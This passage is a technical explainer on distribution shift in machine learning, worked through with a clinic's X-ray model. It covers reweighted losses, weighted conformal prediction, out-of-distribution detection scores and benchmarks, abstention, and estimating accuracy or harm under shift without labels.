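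Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss function, not the size of the network. They replace the exponential tail of cross-entropy with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/m, where m is the margin. A weight of 4 then gives a loss of 4/m, the same as for an unweighted example with a quarter of the margin. Because the weight corresponds to a ratio between margins rather than a fixed difference, it matters just as much when margins are large. In experiments with neural networks, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

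Surprisingly, their theory also led them to cube the usual weights in a model of label shift with one common and one rare class. Cubing makes the weights more uneven, the opposite of flattening them. A linear classifier trained this way has an error that approaches zero with enough data. In the same setting, ordinary weighted training eventually reaches a boundary whose error is always at least one in eight.

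Other methods change the weights during training, for example by giving more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, show that this does not solve the problem. They fitted a linear model with 784 parameters to five images of a zero and one image of a one. Ordinary unweighted training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM), fixed weights and changing weights all led to the same parameters. They prove similar results for very wide networks, provided the changing weights eventually settle at positive values. Regularisation can make a difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the model's fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues suggest new loss functions as one way forward, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' results.

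Retraining only the last layer of a network may also help. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting in this case, where the model has fewer adjustable parameters than training examples. Such a model often cannot fit every label, so weighting the examples still affects which errors it makes.

Vo (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*. The effect of the weights disappeared after about 230 epochs. L2 regularisation again restored part of the effect and dropout did not. L2 did not help when one class had far fewer training images than the other.

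Vo also tested covariate shift directly, by training a network to tell animals from vehicles while changing the proportions of cats to dogs and cars to trucks. Weighting barely changed test accuracy, but every version of the network, including one trained without shift, was right only about 50.3% of the time. Guessing would do about as well on two equally common classes, so the experiment cannot show whether weighting works.

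The evidence on deep networks therefore comes mostly from class weights and from theory. A clinic can test whether weights affect its own network, without new diagnoses, by training one network with weights and one without and comparing their predictions for the branch's patients. If the predictions differ no more than those of two unweighted networks trained from different random starting points, the weights have had no detectable effect.

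### Prediction sets that allow for the shift

The clinic can also use weights to correct a model's uncertainty estimates without retraining the model. Conformal prediction builds prediction sets that contain the true diagnosis, say, 90% of the time. It gives each held-out source patient a score for how poorly the model's output fits the true diagnosis, for example 1 minus the probability the model gave to that diagnosis. It then finds a threshold that about 90% of the scores do not exceed. The set for a new patient contains every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

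This works because, without a shift, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any rank among the held-out scores. Under covariate shift, that is no longer true. Suppose the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of young patients and 70% of old ones. They then contain it for 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90% of source patients, but for only 75% of patients at the branch.

In 2019 Tibshirani and colleagues adapted the method by weighting the scores. If the new patient has input x, each held-out patient i counts with probability

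w(xᵢ) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

where the sum runs over all held-out patients. The new patient's own share, w(x) divided by the same total, counts as an infinitely high score because the true one is unknown. The threshold is the lowest value at which the probabilities of all scores up to that value add up to at least 90%. At the branch, the old patients' scores count for more and raise the threshold, so the sets become larger.

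If the density ratio is exact and the shift is a covariate shift, these sets contain the right diagnosis for patients at the branch at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is. This rate is an average over all those patients, so it may still be lower for one age group than for the other. The guarantee is only approximate if the ratio is estimated.

The method also gives sensible results for patients unlike those in the source data. With 100 held-out patients whose weights add up to 100, a new patient with a weight above 11.1 would account for more than 10% of the total. No finite threshold could then cover 90% of the total weight, so the set would contain every possible diagnosis, and the clinic would know not to rely on the model for that patient.

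## Recognising single inputs the model should not answer

A prediction set that contains every possible diagnosis is a warning about one patient, while a batch test gives a warning about the whole stream of patients. Either warning can be right when the other is absent. In an outbreak, the patient population changes and the share of pneumonia cases may rise from 0.1% to 5%, although every X-ray is of a kind the model was trained on. If a vet sends an X-ray of a dog to the clinic's server by mistake, the model should not answer it, but one image in 10,000 is too few for a batch test to detect.

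An out-of-distribution input is one unlike anything the source distribution would plausibly produce. A detector scores each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) distinguishes semantic shift, where an input belongs to a new class, from covariate shift, where a familiar class looks different. A chest X-ray model given a photo of a dog cannot label it correctly, because "dog" is not one of its classes, but the model may still be right about a pneumonia patient whose X-ray came from a new scanner.

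### Scores from the model's outputs

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They score each input by its largest softmax probability, max over k of p(y = k|x), and flag inputs with low scores as out-of-distribution.

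In one study, a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, so the top probability is a poor measure of how far to trust an answer. But a randomly chosen digit still scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time. This percentage is called the AUROC (or AUC), and guessing gives 50%. The top probability was worse at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones that resembled them. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC against blog text was only 61%.

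Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between a network's internal scores. With two classes, internal scores of 10 and 2 give a top probability of 99.97%, and so do scores of 2 and −6. The energy score, which dates from 2020, also takes account of their overall level:

energy = −log Σ exp(z_k)

where z_k is the internal score for class k. The energy is about −10 in the first case and −2 in the second. Familiar inputs tend to produce high internal scores, so a high energy suggests a foreign input.

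### Distance and disagreement

The Mahalanobis score uses the network's embeddings. It averages the training embeddings of each class to find a centre μ_c, and estimates a covariance matrix Σ that describes how embeddings spread around their centres. The score for an input with embedding e(x) is its squared distance to the nearest centre:

min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The inverse matrix makes the score measure distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. If embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, an input 5 units from the centre scores 25 in the first but 0.25 in the second. A later version, Mahalanobis++, first scales every embedding to the same length. The k-nearest-neighbours score instead measures the distance to the closest training examples.

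An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points. Its uncertainty has two parts:

H(average prediction) = average H(prediction) + disagreement

Here H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a fifty-fifty prediction and 0 for a certain one. If every network gives an X-ray a 50% chance of pneumonia, the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the individual predictions are both 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. The X-ray is ambiguous but may be ordinary. If half the networks are certain of pneumonia and half are certain of its absence, the average prediction is again 50%, but each network's entropy is 0. The disagreement is then 1 bit, because the training data did not determine how to read such an image.

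Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that this disagreement disappears as the amount of familiar data grows, even though foreign inputs can still occur. They tested a related method, which keeps a range of plausible values for the last layer's parameters, on a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that detection got worse as the training set grew.

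### Training on known outliers

Outlier exposure adds foreign examples to the training data and trains the network to be uncertain about them:

loss = average loss on familiar examples + α × average loss on outliers

The target for each outlier is an equal probability for every class, and α sets the weight of this second term. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way, it became better at detecting most collections of new classes, though not handwritten digits, but its accuracy on familiar classes fell by more than 10% when the images looked different. A clinic using this method might detect the dog but misread more images from a new scanner.

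The network could also learn an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reject hamsters and mice.

Detectors fitted on outliers are usually tested on new images from the same outlier collections, which can hide poor performance on other collections. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted linear detectors to trained networks' embeddings of familiar images and known outliers. For networks trained on ImageNet, the AUROC was 98.9% on new images from an outlier collection used in fitting, but 91.7% on a collection left out. A score that used no outliers reached 89.1%. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% reached by the score that used no outliers.

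Their explanation is geometric. Let Δ be the distance from the average familiar embedding to the average embedding of one outlier collection, in units of the usual spread, and let θ be the angle between that direction and the average direction of the other collections. For a linear detector, the separation lost by leaving out the collection is

Δ(1 − cos θ)

Foreign images do not all lie in the same direction, so the detector learns to recognise a particular collection rather than foreign images in general. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection did not cause this problem.

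### Why density models can prefer foreign images

A density model estimates p(x) directly and can be used to flag images with low likelihood, but this method can miss unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues cite several studies from 2018 and 2019 in which deep generative models gave unfamiliar images higher likelihood than familiar ones.

Even a perfect model of familiar images can assign higher likelihood to foreign ones. Suppose a familiar image consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-likelihood of an image is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared numbers. For a typical familiar image, the sum is about 1,000, so the log-likelihood is about 500 below the constant. For a foreign image with less contrast, whose numbers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the sum is about 250, so the log-likelihood is only about 125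 below the constant. The foreign image's likelihood is higher by a factor of about e^375, although the source of the familiar images would almost never produce such an image. The density is highest near an image of all zeros, but that region is so small that almost no familiar images fall in it.

A detector could also flag inputs with unusually high likelihoods. Li and colleagues reply that different definitions of "typical" lead to different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

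They also argue that p(x) is the wrong quantity, because whether x is foreign also depends on how likely it is under the foreign distribution. In their example, familiar values are normal with mean 0 and foreign values are normal with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar values rates −2 and 2 as equally suspicious and has an AUROC of 86%. A model with its mean far below zero fits the familiar values very badly, but it ranks larger values as more foreign and so has an AUROC of 92%.

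### New classes on current benchmarks

Benchmarks usually set the threshold so that 5% of familiar inputs cause false alarms, then report the share of foreign inputs the detector misses, often written FPR@95. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On three collections of very different images, the softmax score missed 51% on average, the energy score 38% and the original Mahalanobis score 63%.

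Features from larger networks, pretrained on more data, have made such images much easier to detect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tried 21 scores on EVA02-L, a large pretrained image classifier. The table shows the lowest miss rate any score achieved.

| Foreign images | Missed |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs | 5.8% |
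| NINCO, inspected to remove ImageNet's classes | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD, inspected in the same way | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The researchers compiled the last collection themselves, from 655 images in ImageNet's validation set that are mislabelled and belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. Among eight pretrained classifiers, the best combination of network and score still missed 64% of these images. They are unusually hard because human annotators had already accepted them as members of ImageNet classes, but a new lung disease could resemble pneumonia just as closely. The table also overstates how well the detectors would work in practice, because an operator cannot pick the best score after seeing the foreign images.

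Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare images with text. A language model generated names of things similar to the 1,000 classes but outside them, and an image that matched these names too well counted as foreign. The best model missed 51% of the foreign images. When they gave it the correct names of the 522 foreign classes, it missed only 6%. Its features could separate most of the images, but the generated list did not cover enough of the foreign classes.

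No score is best for every network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that simple probability scores were best at catching ordinary mistakes. For detecting new classes, the best scores depended on the network and on how much those classes differed from the training classes. The arrangement of a network's training embeddings could be used to predict a shortlist of good scores, without any out-of-distribution images.

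Errors in a benchmark can matter more than the choice of score. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 32.6%, worse than guessing, on a collection of scanned documents. The benchmark counted memos as foreign, although both the model and the detector were trained on them. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

### Familiar classes that look different

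*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) tested many of the same scores on altered or newly collected images of ImageNet's own classes. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for a pretrained vision transformer.

| Images | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs, collected as ImageNet's were | 58 | 54 | 59 | 58 |
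| AI-generated images | 59 | 53 | 59 | 60 |
| Photographs with noise, blur and similar damage | 75 | 74 | 75 | 75 |
| Paintings, sketches and other renderings | 67 | 73 | 86 | 86 |

Small changes were nearly undetectable. The last layers of a classifier mainly keep the information that distinguishes the classes, and Gabetni and colleagues found that the middle layers separate altered images from ordinary ones better. They trained a detector on features from these middle layers, using images known to be familiar and an unlabelled mix of familiar and altered images. Its average AUROC was 98% when half the unlabelled images were altered and 92% when 5% were. Such a detector needs unlabelled data that already contains shifted images, so it cannot recognise the first image from a new scanner.

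### Can an input be foreign without reference to a task?

An operator may not want an alarm for these images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a "full-spectrum" test, in which images of familiar classes count as in-distribution even when they look different from the training images. An alarm for a sketch of a cat is therefore an error in that test, but Gabetni and colleagues count it as a success, so no detector can satisfy both criteria.

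This conflict supports the objection that "out-of-distribution" cannot be defined independently of the task. Any image could have come from countless distributions, and the image alone does not determine which differences matter. The X-ray of a dog is out-of-distribution for a pneumonia model but may be in-distribution for a program that checks whether X-rays are overexposed.

Li and colleagues raise a related objection to detectors built on classifiers, which is that a classifier learns the features that separate its own classes, and a foreign input may not differ in those features. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its embeddings of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 54%. Low confidence doesn't reliably identify foreign inputs either, since familiar ImageNet photographs often have low confidence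 when they contain several objects. Detection improves only slowly with larger networks. With the biggest pretrained network they tried, even a linear classifier trained on embeddings of both familiar and foreign inputs had an AUROC below 95% on ImageNet-OOD.

According to *OODBench* (2026), research has moved from detecting new classes towards detecting any input that the model will get wrong. This definition explicitly depends on the model and its task, and it matches what an operator wants to avoid. But it doesn't distinguish a blurred X-ray, which a clinic should retake, from a photo of a dog, which it should discard.

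Another reply is to define foreign inputs as those that fit none of the listed labels, as Rozumnyi and colleagues do. Their annotators could check whether an image belonged to any of the 1,000 classes, so the question of whether it was foreign had a definite answer for that task. Balachandran adds that some apparent failures disappear when errors in the benchmark are corrected. Even after his correction, a classifier given foreign examples could separate them from other inputs far better than the detectors could.

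The objection therefore counts more against a universal detector than against one built for a stated purpose. A clinic can list the inputs its model should refuse, such as animals, children and other parts of the body, and measure how many of each kind the detector catches. The clinic would learn little about how well the detector catches kinds missing from the list.

### Refusing to answer

A model abstains when it declines to answer and passes the case to a person. Suppose a clinic's model reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 50 wrong. The clinic ranks all 1,000 X-rays by the model's confidence and lets the model abstain on those with the lowest confidence.

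| Share answered | Cases refused | Wrong answers | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 95% | 50 | 31 | 3.3% |
| 80% | 200 | 16 | 2.0% |

The first 50 refusals prevent 19 errors, while the next 150 prevent 15. If the score were useless, the error rate would stay near 5% however many cases the model refused. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier plot the error rate against the share of cases answered and compare scores by the area under this curve, so a lower area is better.

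The total error also depends on how accurately a person reads the refused cases. The model would have misread 34 of the 200, or 17%. If a radiologist misreads 10% of them, the total falls from 50 errors to 36. If the radiologist also misreads 17%, the total stays at 50. These cases are harder than average, so the clinic has to allow more time for them.

When the model refuses to classify an X-ray, the radiologist must make a full diagnosis and should not take the refusal as evidence for or against pneumonia. Knowing why the model refused helps the radiologist decide what to do next. A faint shadow needs a careful reading, a badly exposed X-ray needs to be retaken, and an X-ray of a dog should go to a vet. If several refused images show the same unfamiliar pattern, the radiologist's diagnoses may be the first labelled examples of a new class.

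### Why most alarms are false

Foreign inputs are often rare, and then even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is foreign, and that a detector catches 95% of foreign inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are foreign and 99,900 are familiar:

correct alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995

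share of alarms that are correct = 95/5,090 = 1.9%

The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. On images as hard as those in Fi-ImageNet-1k, of which the detector catches about 35%, only 0.7% of alarms would be correct. Staff who see so many false alarms may start to ignore them.

AUROC hides this problem because it does not depend on how common foreign inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. With the rates above, precision would be 95% on a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and foreign images, but that figure is a poor guide to precision in a clinic where foreign images are rare.

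A second detector can reduce false alarms. If it had the same rates and made its errors independently, running it on the 5,090 alarms would leave about 90 foreign inputs and 250 familiar ones, so 27% of the remaining alarms would be correct. However, the errors of two scores from the same network are unlikely to be independent.

### Measuring coverage before launch

All these detectors examine inputs after a model is in use. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose to estimate beforehand how much of the expected input range the training data cover. They divide inputs into discrete states, such as combinations of activity and sensor position for a fitness tracker. The blind-spot mass is the total probability of the states that have fewer than τ training examples:

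B(τ) = Σ P(s), summed over all states s with N(s) < τ

where P(s) is the probability of state s in use and N(s) is its number of training examples.

For τ = 1, this is the probability of meeting a state with no examples. The classical Good–Turing method estimates it by dividing the number of states that occur exactly once by the number of examples. Suppose a clinic sorts 1,000 X-rays by age group, scanner and body position, and 30 combinations occur once each. If the clinic removed one X-ray at random, there would be a 3% chance that its combination no longer appeared in the data. About 3% of future X-rays should therefore show a new combination.

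Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95% at τ = 5 for both wearable-sensor data and 275 hospital admissions. This figure depends heavily on how finely they define the states. For the hospital data, a state is the first four digits of the main diagnosis code, and only about 14 of the 275 admissions had a code that occurred at least five times. Broader diagnostic groups would give a lower figure. The sensor data reached 95% only when the states were especially fine, so the agreement between the two datasets is weak evidence of a general rule.

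The calculation also differs from the Good–Turing method named in the paper's title. Pal and colleagues used the observed frequency of each state as its probability, which gives every unseen state a probability of zero. With τ = 1, their calculation would always return a blind-spot mass of zero.

A large blind-spot mass does not by itself mean low accuracy. Pal and colleagues write overall accuracy as

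accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on supported states + B × accuracy on blind states

which is true by definition. With B = 95%, nearly everything depends on the accuracy on blind states, and a model may do well on a rare diagnosis code that resembles a common one. The clinic would have to measure this with labelled examples. The estimate also assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the future inputs, so it can reveal rare cases before launch but cannot anticipate a new scanner.

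## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones without labels

An alarm means that the inputs have changed, but the operator needs to know whether the model now makes more mistakes. The operator can find out directly by collecting correct labels for some of the new inputs and counting the errors. Because labels are often slow or expensive to get, researchers have looked for ways to judge harm from unlabelled inputs. Each relies on an assumption about the shift that cannot be confirmed from the inputs alone.

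### What unlabelled data cannot show

Suppose a hospital changes its criteria for pneumonia, so that patients with only a faint shadow on their X-ray no longer qualify:

Before: 30% of X-rays show a faint shadow, and their correct label is "pneumonia".

After: 30% of X-rays show a faint shadow, and their correct label is "no pneumonia".

A model that flags these X-rays goes from being right about all of them to wrong about all of them, so its accuracy falls by 30 percentage points. But the X-rays have the same distribution as before, and so does anything a detector could compute from them, including the model's own scores. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will therefore raise an alarm 5% of the time, whether it uses a hundred X-rays or a million.

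Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even an analyst who knows the source distribution p(x, y) and the target input distribution q(x) exactly can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if some assumption about the shift leaves a single possible q(y|x). Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

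In the cough example, suppose a model flags every patient who coughs, and the share of coughers rises from 10% to 14%. Under label shift, the model still errs on 10% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so its error rate stays at 10%. Under covariate shift, more than 99% of the coughers are still healthy, so the error rate rises to 13.9%. Because the unlabelled data are the same in both cases, a method that estimates the error rate correctly in one must get it wrong in the other.

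### Shifts that do no harm

A test can also detect a shift that does not reduce accuracy, or even one that raises it. In COIL-100, a test detected that objects had been turned to new angles, but the classifier recognised them as well as before. *When to Trust a PFN* reports results for 15 existing detectors on Adult Income, a census table for predicting whether a person's income is high. The model was 82% accurate on ordinary rows and 91% accurate on shifted ones, yet 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm on nearly every shifted batch.

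Whether a change in the inputs does harm depends partly on the model. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) studies models that stay fixed while their inputs drift. A model's score changes at a rate equal to its slope in the direction of the drift times the speed of the drift. If a scanner's images gradually become brighter, a model that gives brightness a large weight may start to flag healthy patients, while a model whose score does not depend on brightness will give the same answers. In Landers's experiment with a gas sensor array, training models to be less sensitive along four directions of drift, estimated before deployment, worked better than doing so along four random directions.

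A model's error can grow while its scores stay steady. If a clinic's patients become older and pneumonia is more common among the old, a model that ignores age will give similar scores but miss more cases. Landers treats this effect as a separate term that the model's slopes do not control, and leaves concept shift out of the analysis.

### Labelling the most unusual examples

Rabanser and colleagues proposed a test of harm that needs a few labels:

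1. If a domain classifier beats chance, pick the inputs that it most confidently assigns to the target.
2. Have an expert label those inputs.
3. Compare the deployed model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on source data. If it is much lower, treat the shift as harmful.

In experiments, the test separated harmful shifts from harmless ones, classing stronger rotation and zooming of MNIST digits as harmful and the difference between MNIST's original training and test sets as harmless. In the same experiments, a good approximation of the target accuracy required 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the total sample, which for 10,000 images would mean 10 to 100 labels.

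The method assumes that the inputs the model newly gets wrong are among those that look most unusual. Suppose 10% of a clinic's X-rays come from a new scanner, and the model is right on 60% of those and 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, but nearly all the labelled X-rays would come from the new scanner, so accuracy measured on them would be about 60%. That sample helps find the problem but gives a misleading estimate of overall accuracy. Conversely, if the most conspicuous change is a harmless black border, the expert may label only images with borders and miss a subtler, harmful change. And when the criteria for pneumonia change but the X-rays do not, the domain classifier cannot do better than chance, so the procedure usually stops at the first step.

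### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Other methods estimate the target accuracy without new labels. One is importance weighting, which gave an error of 21% for the branch in the retirement town. It works under covariate shift, or under label shift if the weights are by class.

Garg and colleagues proposed a method based on the model's confidence, called average thresholded confidence (ATC). Let s(x) be a confidence score, such as the largest softmax probability. ATC first chooses a threshold t on held-out source data so that

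share of source inputs with s(x) < t = error rate on source data

and then estimates

error rate on target data = share of target inputs with s(x) < t

Suppose a clinic's model is right on 900 of 1,000 held-out source X-rays. The 100 least confident predictions score below 0.70, so the threshold t is 0.70. In a new batch of 1,000 X-rays, 180 score below 0.70, so the estimated error rate is 18% and the estimated accuracy is 82%.

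The threshold corrects for a model that is overconfident on source data. If the average confidence on that data were 97%, using it as the accuracy estimate would overstate accuracy by 7 points, whereas ATC matches the true 90% by construction. ATC assumes only that the number of answers below the threshold equals the number of errors, so some of those answers can be correct. The target estimate is right only if the two numbers are still equal at the same threshold after the shift.

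Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text datasets with several kinds of network. The shifts included corruptions such as blur, newly collected photographs, and new subgroups within known classes. ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Some of those methods needed calibrated probabilities on the target data, which networks calibrated on source data seldom produce. Others needed labelled data from several earlier shifts to learn how a measured distance between datasets relates to accuracy. ATC needs neither, but Garg and colleagues state that it must fail on some shifts, which follows from their impossibility result.

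One such failure occurs when the clinic changes its criteria for pneumonia but the X-rays stay the same. Suppose the new criteria reverse the diagnosis for 200 of every 1,000 patients, of whom the model previously diagnosed 180 correctly and 20 incorrectly. It now diagnoses 900 − 180 + 20 = 740 patients correctly, or 74%. The confidence scores don't change, so about 100 of 1,000 still fall below 0.70, and ATC still estimates 90% accuracy. Importance weighting also gives 90%, because no kind of X-ray has become more or less common and every weight is 1.

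### Disagreement between models

If two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Two models that disagree on 20% of X-rays therefore have an average error rate of at least 10%. Separately trained models tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so rising disagreement can be a sign of a harmful shift.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan made this sign stronger with Detectron, the method introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. Detectron trains a small ensemble to contradict the deployed model on a batch of new inputs while staying accurate on labelled source data. The alarm depends on how often the ensemble contradicts the deployed model on that batch.

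This works because the training data constrain a model's answers more for some inputs than for others. The source data contain many images similar to an ordinary X-ray, with known diagnoses, so a new model can hardly change the answer for that X-ray without getting those patients wrong. Few or no source images resemble an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner, so a new model can reverse the deployed model's answer with little loss of accuracy on the source data. If the ensemble disagreed with the deployed model on about 5 of 100 ordinary X-rays but on 30 of 100 new ones, the source data would support the deployed model's answers much less firmly on the new batch.

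Disagreement between the models tracks harm more closely than a plain comparison of inputs does, because a brighter image causes little disagreement if the source data still determine its diagnosis. But disagreement shows only that the answers are uncertain, and the deployed model may still be right. Agreement can also mislead, because after the change in criteria, all models trained on the old diagnoses would give the same wrong answer for the faint shadows.

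### A study of tabular foundation models

*When to Trust a PFN* extends the idea to models for tables, such as patient records with one row per person. A prior-fitted network, or PFN, is trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table with some labelled rows and some unlabelled ones, it predicts the missing labels without further training. The study used two such models, TabPFN and TabICL.

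Training an ensemble of PFNs would take too much computation, so the CALD detector briefly adjusts only the model's final part, the decoder. It trains the decoder to predict the known labels of a small "anchor" set from the source data while disagreeing with the model's original predictions on a new batch. On familiar batches these two aims conflict, and the error on the anchor set stays high. On foreign batches they hardly interfere with each other, so the anchor error falls. CALD records the anchor error for 50 familiar batches and raises an alarm if the error for a new batch is in the lowest 5% of that range of results. If its settings are fixed in advance, its false alarm rate is at most 0.05 + 1/51, or about 7%.

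The researchers tested it on 14 datasets, seven of them with harmful shifts, which they defined as those that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. Each batch had 128 rows. Some datasets contained images or text, which other networks first converted to rows of numbers. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the seven datasets with harmful shifts and the seven without.

| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
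|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Largest softmax probability | 95% | 45% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 17% |

The maximum mean discrepancy raised an alarm for almost any change, harmful or not. CALD with TabICL did better, but its lead over the simple softmax score comes from Adult Income, where accuracy rose by 9 points. The anchor error also rose on that dataset, and CALD raises an alarm only when this error falls. On the other six harmless shifts, CALD with TabICL raised no alarm 50% of the time, compared with 52% for the softmax score.

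In a second experiment, with TabPFN on 15 datasets, an alarm required both a low anchor error and a drop in the model's average confidence. The share of harmless shifts that raised no alarm rose from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. However, the drop in confidence alone raised no alarm on 76% of harmless shifts and detected 97% of harmful ones, so adding the anchor error improved performance on harmless shifts by 7 points but reduced detection of harmful ones by 20. Relying on confidence is risky in general, because an overconfident model would suppress true alarms.

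The researchers also created two kinds of shift in ten datasets. They produced label shift by resampling the rows to change the class frequencies, and concept shift by swapping the class labels without changing the inputs. The table gives CALD's AUROC in per cent for telling shifted batches from unshifted ones, where guessing gives about 50.

| Dataset | No shift | Label shift | Concept shift | Accuracy lost under concept shift |
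|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 51 | 98 | 51 | 65 points |
| Waterbirds (photographs) | 56 | 92 | 56 | 98 points |
| PACS (images in several styles) | 60 | 100 | 57 | 97 points |
| Bank Marketing | 61 | 57 | 60 | 83 points |
| UCI Heart | 88 | 76 | 87 | 52 points |
| Covertype (forest types) | 57 | 100 | 79 | 87 points |

CALD was better at detecting label shift, which barely affected accuracy, than concept shift, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 points. Its AUROC for label shift was between 92% and 100% on seven of the ten datasets. For concept shift, the AUROC on nine datasets stayed within 3 points of its value without any shift.

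The detector could not detect concept shift from the inputs, since they were the same before and after. The one exception, Covertype, arose because the way rows were sampled slightly changed the inputs. The label shift results are more informative about the detector. It missed the shift on Bank Marketing and on a table of diabetes patients because the classes in those tables have similar inputs, so even a large change in class frequencies hardly changes the inputs overall. On UCI Heart, the figure of 88% without any shift means that the comparison was unreliable. The experiment used only two random seeds, so small differences between datasets mean little.

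### Which shifts occur in real tables?

Concept shift is invisible without labels, and how much this matters depends on how common it is. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined how common it is in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, using WhyShift, a collection of five tables from the US census and traffic records. They trained models on one place or period and tested them on another, using 22 methods and more than 86,000 configurations.

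They then divided each loss of accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed p(y|x). The method compares the source and target on inputs that are common in both, by weighting the data to follow

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is large only where p(x) and q(x) are both large. Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% on the source, 88% on source people weighted this way, 79% on target people weighted this way and 78% on the whole target. The two weighted groups have the same inputs, so the 9 points between them must come from a different relation between inputs and labels. That is 75% of the total loss of 12 points. The calculation requires labels from the target, so it explains a loss after the fact and cannot predict one.

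| Task | Source and target | Accuracy lost | Share due to changed p(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Long taxi ride | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
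| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| High income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift by resampling, as an example of covariate shift. In 87% of the 169 source-target pairs with losses above 8 points, a change in p(y|x) accounted for more than half of the loss. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%.) Because all these pairs have large losses, the figure shows what usually causes a large loss, not how common each kind of shift is.

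Missing variables are the likely reason. Income in Puerto Rico may depend on how well a person speaks English, which matters less for comparing people within California, and the original table had no column for it. When the researchers added that column from the census, much of the loss due to p(y|x) disappeared, so the apparent concept shift was partly a covariate shift in an unrecorded variable. Adding the column made no significant difference for a move from California to South Dakota. Images and text usually contain most of what a person needs to label them, so Liu and colleagues expect changes in p(y|x) to be rarer there.

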